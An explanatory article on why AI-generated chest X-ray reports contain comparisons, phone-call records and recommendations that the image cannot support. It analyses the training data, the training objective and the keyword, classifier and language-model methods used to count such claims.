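# Why generated chest X-ray reports assert comparisons, communications and recommendations that the image cannot support

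## What can a chest X-ray report say that the image cannot support?

In a chest X-ray report, a radiologist, a doctor who specializes in reading medical images, describes what the X-ray shows and what it means for the patient. Since the late 2010s, researchers have trained AI systems to draft these reports. The drafts read well, but many contain statements about things an X-ray cannot show, such as how the lungs looked last week, which doctor received a phone call, or what scan the patient should have next. Radiologists write such statements every day and have good reason to.

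### What goes into a report, and into a report generator

The American College of Radiology's *ACR Practice Parameter for Communication of Diagnostic Imaging Findings*, last revised in 2025, treats the final report as the definitive record of an examination and as the radiologist's response to the clinician who ordered it. The clinician should supply the relevant signs and symptoms, ideally with a question for the radiologist to answer. This reason for the examination, called the indication, appears near the top of the report, along with the technique (how the technologist took the images) and the comparison (which earlier studies the radiologist had available). The findings section then describes what the radiologist sees. The impression gives the conclusion, which *Guidance in Radiology Report Summarization* (2023) defines as including inferences and any recommendations. *Learning to Summarize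 Radiology Findings* (2018) cites studies, one of them from 1988, in which more than half of referring physicians read only the impression.

Much of what the College asks for is not in the image. It says radiologists should compare the X-ray with earlier examinations "when appropriate and available", and suggest follow-up studies where these would clarify the diagnosis. A radiologist who finds something urgent, such as a pneumothorax (air trapped between the lung and the chest wall) or a badly misplaced tube, should notify the treating doctor quickly and document this, for example by recording the date, time, method and name of the person who received the message. The report is one of the best places for that record.

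A report generator is a model that takes a chest X-ray, sometimes with other inputs, and writes a radiology report. It usually writes only the findings section. In September 2026, Jeong, Li and colleagues (2026, *Reporting Practice Matters*) counted 29 entries for findings alone on ReXrank, a public leaderboard for these models, and nine for findings and impression together. Findings-only reports can still contain comparisons, because radiologists put them in the findings, the impression or both, depending on their preference.

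The models' inputs vary far more than their reports, so two models can produce the same sentence with very different grounds for it. In *Comparative Evaluation of Generative AI Models for Chest Radiograph Report Generation*, Lim, Lee and colleagues (2025) ran five models on a single frontal film with no clinical information. Jeong and colleagues gave their nine models the images plus the indication, technique and comparison sections of the current examination, but nothing from earlier ones. In *MAIRA-2*, Bannur, Bouzid and colleagues (2024) built a model that requires only the current frontal image but can also take a side view, an earlier frontal image and the earlier report.

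### One report, sentence by sentence

In *Pragmatic Radiology Report Generation*, Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (2023) wrote a synthetic report to show how little of a typical report comes from the image alone. The indication describes a woman with a previous aspiration pneumonia (a lung infection from inhaled material) and a history of congestive heart failure (CHF), in which the heart pumps too weakly and fluid can collect in the lungs.

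The impression opens by naming two views, PA (the beam passes from back to front) and lateral (from the side), and an earlier study that the radiologist compared them with. The view names come from the record of how the technologist took the images, and the radiologist needed the earlier study to make the comparison.

The next statement is that the lungs are hyperinflated "due to airway obstruction or emphysema". The image supports the hyperinflation, but the cause is a diagnosis, which a radiologist reaches by combining the image with general medical knowledge.

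The report then lists two negative findings. The lateral view shows a granuloma, a small and usually harmless nodule, but no pneumonia; the heart is of normal size, and there is no pulmonary edema (fluid in the lungs) related to CHF. A radiologist can check both absences on the film, but cannot tell from it why the report mentions these two conditions and leaves out others, such as pneumothorax. The reason is that the indication names pneumonia and CHF. Nguyen and colleagues measured this effect in MIMIC-CXR, a public, de-identified set of 377,110 chest X-ray images with their reports, which many developers use to train and test report generators. Among reports that either denied pneumothorax or did not mention it, radiologists wrote an explicit denial in 42.7% when the indication mentioned the condition and in 9.1% when it did not. The corresponding figures for pneumonia were 25.0% and 8.9%.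 The indication therefore largely determines which negatives appear, though the image alone is enough to support a statement such as "No pneumothorax."

The sentence on the right pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) draws on the most sources. The image shows that the effusion is tiny. The removal of a pleural tube is treatment history, since a removed tube leaves no reliable sign on the film. The comparison with large effusions on earlier films is a prior comparison, meaning wording that relates the current image to an earlier study. The radiologist then finds nothing to suggest cancer in the chest. The film can support this denial too, though this time nothing in the indication prompted it.

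"An urgent CT thorax is suggested given the rapid growth of granuloma" is a recommendation, which requires clinical judgment. The stated reason, rapid growth, also implies a comparison with an earlier image, because one image cannot show growth. The last sentence states that someone gave the findings to a doctor by phone at 4:00 p.m. Only a record of the call, or the person who made it, can support that.

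Nguyen and colleagues sort these dependencies into seven input factors, shown below with examples from the sample report.

| Input | What it contributes | In the sample report |
|---|---|---|
| X-ray image(s) | Positive observations | Hyperinflated lungs, tiny effusion |
| Indication | Positive and negative observations | No pneumonia, no edema related to CHF |
| Previous studies | Comparisons | Effusions formerly large |
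| Previous treatment, medical history | Mentions of procedures | Pleural tube removed |
| Communication information | Mentions of messages passed on | Phone call at 4:00 p.m. |
| Image view | Mentions of the view | PA and lateral |
| Medical expertise, knowledge of the patient's situation | Recommendations | Urgent CT |

They object that the usual task requires a model to produce a full report, with content from six rows of this table, from a single image that supports only the first. They call the rest "uninferable information" and removed most of it from the training reports.

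### Unsupported, misread, missing

An unsupported claim is a statement that nobody could derive from the inputs the model received, whether or not it is true. Similar definitions appear in earlier research on automatic summarization. Maynez and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, distinguish summaries that misrepresent the source document from those that add material from outside it. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, describe the second kind, "extrinsic" hallucination, as output that the source neither supports nor contradicts, and note that it is not always wrong.

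A chest X-ray report can make a correct claim that the image does not support. *Improving Radiology Report Generation Systems by Removing Hallucinated References to Non-existent Priors* (Ramesh, Chi and Rajpurkar, 2022) includes an example, with a radiologist's report printed beside three machine-written ones for the same patient. The radiologist, who had the earlier film, wrote that the heart's outline was slightly enlarged and unchanged. A generator called R2Gen, working from the current X-ray, wrote that the cardiac and mediastinal silhouettes (the outlines of the heart and of the tissue between the lungs) "are stable". R2Gen was right about the heart, but it had no earlier film to compare and could have written the same words for a patient whose heart had doubled in size. Ramesh and colleagues therefore mark the references to earlier studies as true in the radiologist's report and as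 hallucinated in the generated ones.

If the model also receives the earlier X-ray, a statement such as "unchanged" can be checked against the images. It may still be wrong, but the error is then a misreading of the two images. Bannur and colleagues used a language model, GPT-4, to split radiologists' reports into single findings, and told it to keep mentions of change "because change is visible when we compare two X-rays". That instruction is right for a model that receives two X-rays. But one of the collections they processed this way, a private set from US hospitals, had no links between a patient's successive studies, so for those patients the model received only the current images, which could not support the mentions of change.

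A misreading differs from a claim that the image cannot support. If a generator reports a pneumothorax on a normal film, a second radiologist can refute it by looking at the film, but the film cannot show whether somebody phoned the ward at 4:00 p.m. An omission is a third kind of fault, in which the report lacks a sentence it should have. The literature often uses one word for all three. *HalluCXR* (Wang and Li, 2026) uses "hallucination" both for a fabricated pneumothorax and for a pleural effusion that the model failed to mention, and none of its eight error categories covers invented comparisons or phone calls. *Visually Irrelevant Hallucinations in Medical Vision-Language Models* (Zou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses the term only for content that a reader can assess on the image. It expressly excludes omissions and anything the image alone cannot settle, so an invented phone call is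 not a hallucination by that definition.

*Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation* (2026) includes the instructions for GREEN, a metric in which a language model counts the errors in a generated report. The instructions list false findings, missing findings and comparisons absent from the reference report as separate errors. But the reference report is the radiologist's original, and a generated comparison can match it by luck, as R2Gen's did. Lim and colleagues come closest to the definition above, because they counted as hallucination any information that a single frontal film could not yield, and scored missed and false findings separately. Even so, the categories are easy to confuse in practice. Their three thoracic radiologists, who did not know who or what had written each report, marked one hallucination in the human-written reports, and on review it was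 one reader's interpretation of an ordinary false-positive finding.

### Boundary cases

Each claim in a report needs to be judged separately, because one sentence may contain several. In "New large right pneumothorax", an example from Nguyen and colleagues, the image supports the finding but not the word "new". Some words can also suggest a comparison without making one. Ramesh and colleagues consulted a physician to sort the uses of "change" in MIMIC-CXR, because "bony change" and "emphysematous change" describe how tissue looks now, without comparing it to anything.

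**Past surgery.** The table assigns procedures to the patient's history, but some operations leave evidence on the film. The radiologist's report that Ramesh and colleagues print mentions three fractured sternotomy wires, the steel loops surgeons use to close the breastbone after opening it. Anyone who sees the wires can state that the patient has had chest surgery, but not when or why. In the same sentence, the radiologist also describes the wires as "unchanged", a comparison that requires an earlier image.

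The indication can also include the patient's history. In one example from Nguyen and colleagues, it mentions a pigtail catheter (a thin drainage tube) "pulled yesterday", and the generated report describes the interval removal of the *left* pigtail chest tube. Their keyword count classed this as a hallucination. By the definition above, only "left" is unsupported, because the removal was in the indication. Another indication contained a request to evaluate interval change but no information about whether anything had changed, so the model's statement that there was no significant change was unsupported.

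Nguyen and colleagues treat mentions of the view as impossible to infer, but concede in a footnote that a model might learn to recognize views from varied images. Often the model does not need to, because the view is labeled in its input. MAIRA-2's prompt marks each image as frontal or lateral, and the technique section may add how the patient was positioned. With this information, a model has good support for naming the view. A model that received only a frontal image has no basis for reporting what a lateral view shows, and Lim and colleagues count such reports as hallucination.

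Lim and colleagues also list lesion sizes and distances as information their models could not have derived. Measuring a size in centimeters requires the image's scale, which a model may not receive. The cardiothoracic ratio, the width of the heart divided by the width of the chest, requires no scale, so the image alone can support it.

**"No prior available"** is also a claim about the hospital's archive, though it sounds more cautious than "unchanged". When MAIRA-2 receives no comparison section, its prompt contains the string "N/A", which means only that nobody supplied the text. In PadChest, a Spanish collection on which Bannur and colleagues trained the model, that section was always missing, although 38% of the training examples came with an earlier study. A generator that receives the line "No comparison available" may repeat it. Without that line, it can report only that it received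 no earlier study. Sometimes the comparison section names an earlier film that the generator does not receive. The report can then state that an earlier study exists, but not what has changed since.

### Do recommendations belong in the class?

Researchers and professional bodies treat recommendations differently. Nguyen and colleagues classed them as uninferable from the image and removed them from the training reports. They describe this choice as conservative and explain that a recommendation often depends on the patient's preference and on urgency. Some of their examples clearly support the removal. One original sentence recommends advising the patient not to palpate an area for fear of irritating it, which no chest X-ray could prompt. Bannur and colleagues also told GPT-4 to leave out recommendations, but for a narrower reason. They wanted only statements that a reader could locate on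 an X-ray or confirm to be absent from it.

The American College of Radiology, however, lists follow-up suggestions among the components of the impression, where appropriate. The Canadian Association of Radiologists' *Communication of Diagnostic Imaging Findings* (2025) describes the ideal report as one that offers an opinion, or else explains its limitations and suggests other tests when necessary. Such a recommendation can follow from a finding by a published rule, just as "emphysema" follows from hyperinflated lungs by medical knowledge. If a definition accepts the diagnosis, there is no obvious reason to exclude the recommendation. Advice is also not true or false in the way that "Dr. Smith was telephoned" is, so it fits awkwardly in a class of factual claims.

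It is better to judge each recommendation by its premises. If a nodule is visible on the film and a guideline calls for CT whenever such a nodule appears, the inputs support recommending CT. Often, though, the rule depends on another fact, such as the patient's age. *CRIMSON* (Baharoon, Heintz et al., 2026), a scoring method that accounts for the patient's age and indication, treats calcium in the wall of the aorta as expected at 75 but as possibly needing action at 25. A model that does not receive the patient's age cannot apply that distinction, however well it reads the film. The sample report's recommendation of an urgent CT is also unsupported, because it depends on the granuloma's reported rapid growth, which a model with only the current X-ray cannot determine.

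## Why do report generators learn to make unsupported claims?

Report generators learn their phrasing from radiologists, who had more information than the models receive. *MIMIC-CXR, a de-identified publicly available database* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2019) describes a collection of reports that radiologists at the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston dictated during routine care between 2011 and 2016. The radiologists could read a short text about the patient's condition and the reason for the examination, and their workstations could display earlier images beside the new one. For the public release, the research team deleted the clinical information that the hospital's record system had added to each report, and blanked out names and dates.

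Much of the missing context can be recovered. The collection contains 227,835 studies from 65,379 patients, so about 71% of the studies follow an earlier one of the same patient. The team also shifted all of a patient's dates by the same amount, which preserves their order, so a developer can usually find the earlier film. But the usual task pairs each image with its report and leaves the earlier film out. For a phone call, the collection's only record is the sentence that mentions it.

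### How often radiologists write these statements

Ramesh and colleagues examined MIMIC-CXR by hand and concluded that its references to earlier studies are variations on 18 keywords. At least one keyword appears in 173,822 reports (76.3%). "Unchanged" appears in 28.5% of reports, "stable" in 19.0%, and "interval", as in "no interval change", in 18.5%. The total probably includes some false matches, such as "degenerative changes" or lung markings that a radiologist calls "increased" on a single film.

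Nguyen and colleagues made their own keyword count of the training reports, and included other kinds of statement that the image cannot support:

| Type of statement | Share of training reports | Keywords or word stems |
|---|---|---|
| Prior comparison | 52.6% | 21 stems, among them "compar", "chang", "new" and "stable" |
| Recommendation | 10.5% | "recommend", "suggest", "should" |
| Communication | 9.6% | "findings", "commun", "report", "convey", "relay", "enter", "submit" |
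| Image view | 6.4% | "ap", "pa", "lateral", "view" |
| Previous procedure | 1.2% | "status" (from "status post") |

The two figures for comparisons differ by 24 percentage points, probably because they count different text. Nguyen and colleagues trained and evaluated their models on the impression alone, and their count of training reports probably covers only that section too, whereas Ramesh and colleagues describe a count of reports. An impression-only count would miss the comparison when a radiologist calls the heart "unchanged" in the findings and then concludes only that there is no acute disease. The choice of keywords cannot explain the gap, because Nguyen and colleagues used all of Ramesh and colleagues' keywords and added four stems, so their count should have been higher on the same text.

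The two teams may also have weighted the reports differently. Nguyen and colleagues list 371,951 training reports, which is far more than the number of studies in MIMIC-CXR and close to the number of images. A report on a frontal and a lateral view therefore seems to count twice, while a report on a single bedside film counts once. If reports on bedside films contain more comparisons, as seems likely, this double counting would lower the percentage further. For a model that writes only impressions, 52.6% is the more relevant figure.

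The figures for communications and recommendations are rougher. One sentence in the sample report, "There are no findings to suggest intrathoracic malignancy", would count as both a communication and a recommendation because it contains "findings" and "suggest". A sentence recording that somebody paged a doctor at 3:10 p.m. might contain none of the keywords. Even if the true share of communication statements were half of the 9.6% counted, a model would still see thousands of them in training.

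### What a model learns when the context is missing

Kang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Structured Radiology Report Generation with Rich Clinical Context*, write out the standard training objective for these models. Training adjusts the model's parameters, θ, to make this quantity as small as possible:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} -\log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here x is the input, y is the radiologist's report, T is its length in tokens (words or pieces of words), and y<sub>t</sub> is the token at position t. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible token, given the input and the preceding tokens. The loss is small when the model assigns high probabilities to the tokens in the radiologist's report.

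Adding up the logarithms gives −log p<sub>θ</sub>(y|x), the negative log-probability of the whole report. (Dividing by T changes the relative weight of long and short reports, but not the argument.) Averaged over many reports, this loss is lowest when p<sub>θ</sub>(y|x) equals p(y|x), the distribution of reports that radiologists write for images like x.

The radiologists, however, were not working from x alone. If c stands for everything else they knew, such as the earlier films, the patient's history and whether they had just phoned the ward, the rules of probability give

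$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_c p(c \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, c)$$

The last factor describes how a radiologist writes when the context is c, and p(c|x) is the probability of that context for a patient with this image. A perfectly trained model therefore writes as a radiologist would if the context were drawn at random from p(c|x). The model has no access to the patient's actual context, and the loss does not train it to leave out sentences that depend on that context.

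Suppose a model cannot distinguish between films in a set, each showing a moderately enlarged heart and clear lungs. For 75% of them, the radiologist had an earlier film, and 80% of those reports call the heart "unchanged". Reports on the other 25% make no comparison. "Unchanged" therefore appears in 0.75 × 0.80 = 60% of all the reports, so the best possible image-only model would assign the word a probability of 60%.

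A model that rarely makes comparisons it cannot check would have a higher training loss. If the model gives "unchanged" its true probability of 60%, its average loss on this choice is 0.67 (using natural logarithms). If it gives the word only 10%, the average loss rises to 1.42, and if it rules the word out, the loss is infinite. Training therefore pushes the model toward making the comparison as often as radiologists do, and scoring methods that compare a draft with the radiologist's original report can reward the same habit.

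How often "unchanged" appears depends on how the software chooses words from the probabilities. If it samples in proportion to them, the word appears in about 60% of the reports on such films. Greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at every step, would produce it every time, because no alternative could have a probability above about 40%. Kang and colleagues used greedy decoding so that others could reproduce their results.

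Greedy decoding can also remove a comparison that most radiologists made. Suppose the 60% is split among "unchanged" (25%), "stable" (20%) and "similar to before" (15%), while the remaining 40% of reports all use "enlarged". Greedy decoding then picks "enlarged". This may partly explain why models do not simply reproduce the rate of comparisons in their training data. When Nguyen and colleagues trained a language model on uncleaned impressions, 23.5% of the impressions it wrote contained a comparison keyword, less than half the rate in the training set. Comparisons are worded in many ways, whereas normal films have stock conclusions such as "No acute cardiopulmonary process". The model received predicted findings and the indication rather than the image, so it is an imperfect test of the formula.

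Unsupported comparisons also tend to occur in groups, because each new token depends on the ones before it. In the training data, a report that opens "In comparison with the study of ___" came from a radiologist who had an earlier study, and more comparisons usually follow. A model that produces this opening will continue in the same way. *Suppressing Prior-Comparison Hallucinations in Radiology Report Generation via Semantically Decoupled Latent Steering*, by Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), includes an example from BiomedGPT, a general biomedical model. The generated impression first compares the film with one from an earlier date, then describes the left pleural effusion as increased, the right effusion and the pulmonary edema as stable, and the severe enlargement of the heart as chronic. The radiologist's impression mentions only pulmonary edema and effusions on both sides, larger on the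 left.

Kang and colleagues describe the same problem in structured reports, which list findings under headings for each organ. In their example, a report lists a pneumothorax with the comment "new from prior exam", although the model had received no earlier examination. They trace this to training reports that contain such phrases.

More training data or a larger model would not remove the problem. Either could help a generator detect a faint pneumothorax, because the evidence is in the image. But when a report makes a comparison, the evidence is not in the image, and either change would only bring the model closer to p(y|x), which already includes the unsupported claims. To remove those claims, a developer has to edit the reports y, add some of c to the input, or replace the training objective.

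### Clues to an earlier study

A chest X-ray contains some information about whether an earlier study exists. An endotracheal tube (a breathing tube in the windpipe) shows that the patient is seriously ill and probably in a hospital bed, where staff take films repeatedly, often to check the tube. Wires from heart surgery and pacemakers also point to earlier imaging, though it may be years old. The patient's position and the look of the image can show that a film is portable, meaning that a technologist took it with a mobile machine, usually at the bedside. About a third of the images in MIMIC-CXR come from portable examinations.

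Some images contain text. Johnson and colleagues removed patients' details and dates from the pixels but kept information useful for reading the film, such as its orientation. Human reviewers checked 6,900 images and found that some still showed the name of a hospital location, such as "MICU" (medical intensive care unit). A model could learn that reports on images with such labels tend to include "unchanged" or "compared to". Johnson and colleagues do not report how often portable films or tubes occur with an earlier study, so the strength of these clues is unknown. In the formula, all these clues act through p(c|x) by making some contexts more probable than others.

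These clues make an invented comparison more likely to be right. Suppose that 90% of patients with a breathing tube have an earlier film, and that the heart looks the same size on both films in 80% of those cases. A model that writes "heart size unchanged" for every patient with a tube will be right 72% of the time without comparing anything. The tube makes it likely that an earlier film exists but is poor evidence of what that film showed. The sentence will be wrong for the other 28% of patients, including everyone whose heart has changed in size, for whom a comparison matters most.

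The same reasoning applies to communications and recommendations. Radiologists phone about urgent findings, so a report of a large pneumothorax is more likely to mention a call, and a model that correctly detects the pneumothorax may also report the call that usually goes with it. A nodule makes a recommendation for CT more likely. But a radiologist who can see from earlier films that the nodule has looked the same for years may not recommend a scan, and a model without those films has to average over both situations.

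The wording of the indication can also prompt a comparison.

Reporting habits differ between hospitals, so a probability learned at one may not hold at another. Lim and colleagues drew their test cases from an emergency department in Seoul, using each patient's initial X-ray. Of the 500 patients who had fever or respiratory symptoms, they excluded 19 (3.8%) because the radiologist's report contained a comparison. The reports there have a median length of five words, so the difference from MIMIC-CXR is partly stylistic. Even so, a model that had learned to write comparisons at the MIMIC-CXR rate would write far more of them than the radiologists in Seoul did. Lim and colleagues print examples of generated reports, which include comparisons by MAIRA-2 and an invented message to a physician by MedVersa, another report generator.

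### Copied sentences and missing names

Some systems retrieve text from a library of existing reports instead of composing sentences. CXR-RePaiR, which Ramesh and colleagues use as their starting point, is one example. One neural network turns the X-ray into a list of numbers, and another does the same for each report or sentence in the library. The system multiplies the two lists element by element and adds up the products to get a similarity score. It then outputs the highest-scoring report or combines a few high-scoring sentences.

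A retrieval-based generator copies every sentence it outputs from reports that radiologists wrote about other patients. If the best match for an image of a large heart is "cardiac silhouette unchanged", the generator copies the whole sentence, including "unchanged", which refers to the other patient's earlier film. The score measures how well the text as a whole matches the image, so a sentence that matches the heart well can be selected even if its comparison has no basis.

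Ramesh and colleagues give an example of this. The radiologist's report mentions a catheter in the right jugular vein, along with surgical wires and clips. The retrieved report correctly includes a right jugular catheter, but it also describes the removal of "various support and monitoring devices" and calls the outlines of the heart and mediastinum stable. Those statements were retrieved along with the catheter finding. A system that combines separate sentences may take them from different patients' reports, so one sentence may imply that there was an earlier film and the next that there was none.

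Retrieval systems repeat phrases roughly as often as they appear in the source reports, much as models that compose their own text do. If 60% of the closest matches in the library contain "unchanged", the system will copy the word about 60% of the time, unless the similarity score ranks sentences without it higher.

De-identification, the removal of details that could reveal who a patient is, affects how invented statements look. Johnson and colleagues replaced each such detail with three underscores and also masked the names of doctors and nurses. A radiologist's record of a call to a named colleague becomes a call to "Dr. ___", while the time of day often remains. The blanks probably make the phrase easier to learn, since thousands of different names and dates have become the same three characters.

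Later processing can remove the underscores as well. *LLM-RG4* (2024), which presents a report generator and a procedure for cleaning its training data, shows a report that repeats the phrase "discussed with dr . by dr ." several times, with no names. One version adds a time, 5:15 pm, and states that the conversation took place by telephone on the day of the study. In a reference report that Li and colleagues print, the missing name makes the text read as if free air in the abdomen "was paged to discuss this finding" at 3:10 p.m. A model trained on such text learns that certain findings go with a phone call and a time, but not who called whom.

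This is useful in one respect, because a reader who sees "Dr. ___" in a draft can tell that something is wrong. *CheXpert Plus* (2024), a large American collection of chest X-rays and reports, instead replaces private details with made-up ones of the same kind, so that any real detail the software missed does not stand out. This technique, known as "hide in plain sight", protects patients better. But a model trained on those reports could learn to write a complete and plausible name and date, which would make an invented phone call harder for a reader to recognize.

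### Does the model look at the image when it writes "unchanged"?

The derivation above ignores the model's internal workings. Li and colleagues examined those of one model, BiomedGPT, in a paper on suppressing comparisons while a trained model writes. BiomedGPT divides the X-ray into small patches and computes a list of numbers for each. Before writing each word, it takes weighted averages of these lists, in a step called cross-attention. A map of the weights shows which parts of the image contributed most to that step.

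The researchers show maps for four words. For "endotracheal" the weights concentrate on the windpipe, and for "cardiopulmonary" on the heart. For "unchanged" and "stable" they are spread out and fall on the background or support devices such as tubes and lines. Li and colleagues infer that habits of language produce the comparison words and override the visual evidence.

That conclusion agrees with the derivation, but four maps are weak evidence for it. The paper gives no count over many reports and no measure of how diffuse the weights are, so the examples may not be typical. They are also ambiguous. "Unchanged" comes from a sentence about support devices, so weights on the devices are in the right place. "Cardiopulmonary" comes from a stock phrase saying there is no acute abnormality, which a model could write without seeing an image, yet the word's map looks well focused. A fairer comparison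 would use other words that describe a state, such as "enlarged" or "clear", because adjectives may lack the obvious location on the film that a noun naming a body part has.

Attention maps also show only which patches the model drew on at each step, not whether the word would have been different without them. The model mixes information between patches before cross-attention begins, so the numbers for a background patch may also contain information about the heart. The model may also have used the heart region when it wrote "silhouette" and carried that information forward to "stable". Attention maps, whether diffuse or focused, therefore do not prove that the model ignored the image or that the image determined the word.

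To find out, researchers would have to change the image, for example by erasing a breathing tube or substituting another patient's film, and measure how this affects the probability that the model writes "unchanged". That probability would fall when the tube is erased if the model uses tubes as a clue to an earlier study, but would hardly change if the word comes purely from language patterns. Li and colleagues did not run this test, and the weights they found on support devices are compatible with either explanation.

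## How are unsupported claims counted, and how reliable are the counts?

Whether "unchanged" is an unsupported claim depends on what the model received, but most counting methods use only the report's text. Researchers search generated reports for references to an earlier study, a message or a recommendation, and count every one as unsupported, reasoning that the model had only the current examination. The count depends on how well the method finds these references, and few researchers have published a check against human readers.

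### Keyword lists

The easiest method is to search the text for words that radiologists use in such statements. Nguyen and colleagues count a report as containing a prior comparison if any of their 21 word stems for comparisons appears in it, and do the same with separate lists for communications and recommendations. A report with six comparisons therefore counts the same as a report with one.

Banerjee, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization for Suppressing Hallucinated Prior Exams in Radiology Report Generation*, use a program to count the sentences in each report that contain any of 43 strings of letters, ignoring capitalization. They drew up the list of strings with radiologists, and it covers only comparisons. The program gives the average number of matching sentences per report and the share of reports with at least one.

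Of the 21 stems on the shorter comparison list, all but "disappear" are also on the longer list in some form. Most of the longer list's 23 additional strings are everyday words such as "more", "less", "lower", "further" and "since". They catch comparisons that the shorter list misses, such as "larger than on Tuesday", but they also match many sentences that contain no comparison. The longer list misses "increasing edema", which the shorter one catches, because it has "increase" and "improve" instead of "increas" and "improv".

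Four invented sentences, each treated as a separate report, show how the lists go wrong:

| Invented sentence | What it contains | Match on the 43 strings of Banerjee and colleagues | Match on the three lists of Nguyen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right lower lobe findings suggest pneumonia. | None of the three | Comparison ("lower") | Communication ("findings"), recommendation ("suggest") |
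| The left effusion has grown over the past week. | Comparison | None | None |
| Dr. Lee notified by phone at 9:20 a.m. | Communication | None | None |
| CT advised for further evaluation. | Recommendation | Comparison ("further") | None |

Every match in the table is a false alarm, and the lists miss all three real claims. The communication and recommendation lists still each produce the correct total of one, because each has one false alarm and one miss. A plausible total is therefore weak evidence that a list finds the right sentences.

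Nguyen and colleagues call their measure a simple heuristic and think it probably underestimates the problem. One result also makes it unclear how they applied the lists. A model they trained on cleaned impressions, without the indication, scored exactly 0% for communications. Since the communications list includes "findings", either the model never wrote a phrase like "no acute findings" or the program used a narrower rule than the printed list.

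### How well do the 43 strings match human readers?

Banerjee and colleagues checked their list against human counts. They had five versions of their model write a report for each of 33 studies, which gave 165 reports. A radiologist or a radiology resident read each report, without knowing which version had written it, and counted the lines that referred to an earlier examination.

The automatic count, made by matching strings, equaled the reader's count for 135 of the 165 reports (82%). It was higher for 22 and lower for the other eight. The automatic count averaged 0.76 references per report and the readers' count averaged 0.63, so the automatic count was about a fifth too high.

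The 82% is less impressive than it sounds, because a program that always answered "none" would have agreed with the readers on 72% of the reports. The paper's percentages for each version imply that the readers found no reference in 119 of the 165 reports.

The check also compares only each report's totals, so a false match on "lower lobe" and a missed "has grown" in the same report would cancel out and count as agreement. The two counts differed by an average of 0.23 lines per report. Together with the averages above, this implies about 30 extra matches and eight missed references across the 165 reports, plus any errors that canceled out.

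The list is better suited to comparing versions of a model than to estimating a rate. On the full test set, it ranked the five versions in the same order as the readers did on the 33 studies, except for two versions that the readers ranked equally. A change in style can still mislead, because a version that writes less about the lower lobes will seem to make fewer comparisons.

Human counts have weaknesses too. Only one person read each report, so the check does not show how closely two readers would have agreed. In *RadCLARE*, a study of software that finds errors in radiology reports, two radiologists annotated 1,000 reports and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.77 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect). They were looking for errors in general, so agreement on references to earlier studies could be higher or lower.

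The readers also counted references to earlier examinations whether or not the model's inputs supported them. Banerjee and colleagues gave their models the indication and comparison sections where these existed, so the readers and the string search could both have counted a sentence that correctly repeated the indication.

No one seems to have checked the communication and recommendation lists in a comparable way. Nguyen and colleagues cleaned 160 sentences by hand, including 20 with communications and 20 with recommendations, but used them to test the software that rewrites reports. The same sentences could have shown how many real communications and recommendations the keywords miss. Until someone runs such a test, the size of the error in the percentages based on these two lists is unknown.

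### FilBERT and the span rate

A trained classifier can use the whole sentence instead of single words. Ramesh and colleagues built one called FilBERT by adding a final layer to BioBERT, a language model trained on biomedical text. The added layer classifies whether a sentence refers to an earlier study. They edited 103 reports by hand to remove such references, then used about 80% of the material for training and 20% for testing. In principle, such a classifier can learn that "has grown over the past week" is a comparison and that "lower" in "lower lobe" is not.

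The choice of training reports limits this advantage. Ramesh and colleagues picked the 103 reports to represent their 18 keywords, so FilBERT's training data may contain few comparisons that use different wording. References to earlier studies are also much more common in those reports than in MIMIC-CXR as a whole, which could lead FilBERT to wrongly flag such references in other reports.

Researchers first used FilBERT to reduce the cost of rewriting MIMIC-CXR with GPT-3. Rewriting every sentence would have cost an estimated $92,000, against $16,560 for only the sentences that FilBERT selected. A false alarm in that role wastes only a few cents. But when researchers use FilBERT to measure how often a model makes comparisons, each false alarm is counted as a comparison.

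Li and colleagues use it in this way, alongside a measure of their own called the history-comparison span rate:

$$\mathrm{HSR}(y)=\frac{|S(y)|}{|y|}$$

Here |y| is the number of tokens in the report y, and |S(y)| is the number of those tokens in listed cue phrases, such as "stable", "compared to" or "no significant change". "Heart size is stable" has one cue word out of four, a rate of 25%. Adding "The lungs are clear" cuts the rate to 12.5%, though the unsupported claim remains. The rate also depends on phrasing, since "no significant change" adds three cue words and "stable" adds only one.

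The cue list also has gaps. Li and colleagues print a generated impression that begins "in comparison with the study of" and later includes "little overall change" and "again there are low lung volumes". None of these phrases is on the list, so the impression scores zero.

Another impression in the same table has a printed rate of zero, even though it contains cues. It describes the heart size and mediastinum as "stable", the effusions as "unchanged" and the edema as showing "interval progression". Three of its 30 words are cues, so the rate should be 10%. The table also gives this impression a FilBERT score of 3.00, although the paper defines that score as a probability. Three of the four sentences make comparisons, so 3.00 is probably the number of sentences that FilBERT flagged.

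Some of the averages are also hard to reconcile. For BiomedGPT on the CheXpert Plus collection, the paper gives an average span rate of 0.158 and an average of 0.18 sentences per impression that contain a cue from the same list. At most 18% of the impressions can then contain a cue, and nearly nine out of ten words in those impressions would have to be cue words to produce that span rate. On MIMIC-CXR, the same model's span rate is 0.008, about one-twentieth as high, while its FilBERT scores on the two collections are almost the same (0.22 and 0.24).

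The two measures can move in opposite directions. When Li and colleagues altered the internal values of a second, smaller model, its span rate fell from 0.011 to zero while its FilBERT score rose from 0.27 to 0.46. The change removed every comparison according to the span rate, but made comparisons far more common according to FilBERT. Someone would have to read the impressions to find out which measure is right.

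### Language models as judges

Researchers can also use a large language model to label each sentence. Banerjee and colleagues had GPT-4 label every sentence in radiologists' reports from MIMIC-CXR as "none", "partial" or "all", according to how much of it depended on an earlier examination. For example, "Consolidation has worsened" is "partial" because it also states that consolidation is present now, while "Heart size is stable" is "all" because it does not say whether the heart is large. The prompt included worked examples for whichever comparison keywords appeared in the report.

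The labels were meant for cleaning the reports, but they also provide a count that can be compared with matches to the 43 strings. In the training reports, GPT-4 labeled 49,059 sentences "partial" or "all", and the strings matched 98% of them. The agreement is partly a result of the method, because keywords determined which examples GPT-4 was given.

The disagreement is among the 58,178 sentences that GPT-4 labeled "none", of which the strings matched 10,583 (18%). Banerjee and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 missed many references to earlier examinations. It probably did, but some of the disputed sentences must be false matches like "lower lobe", and the two totals cannot show how many.

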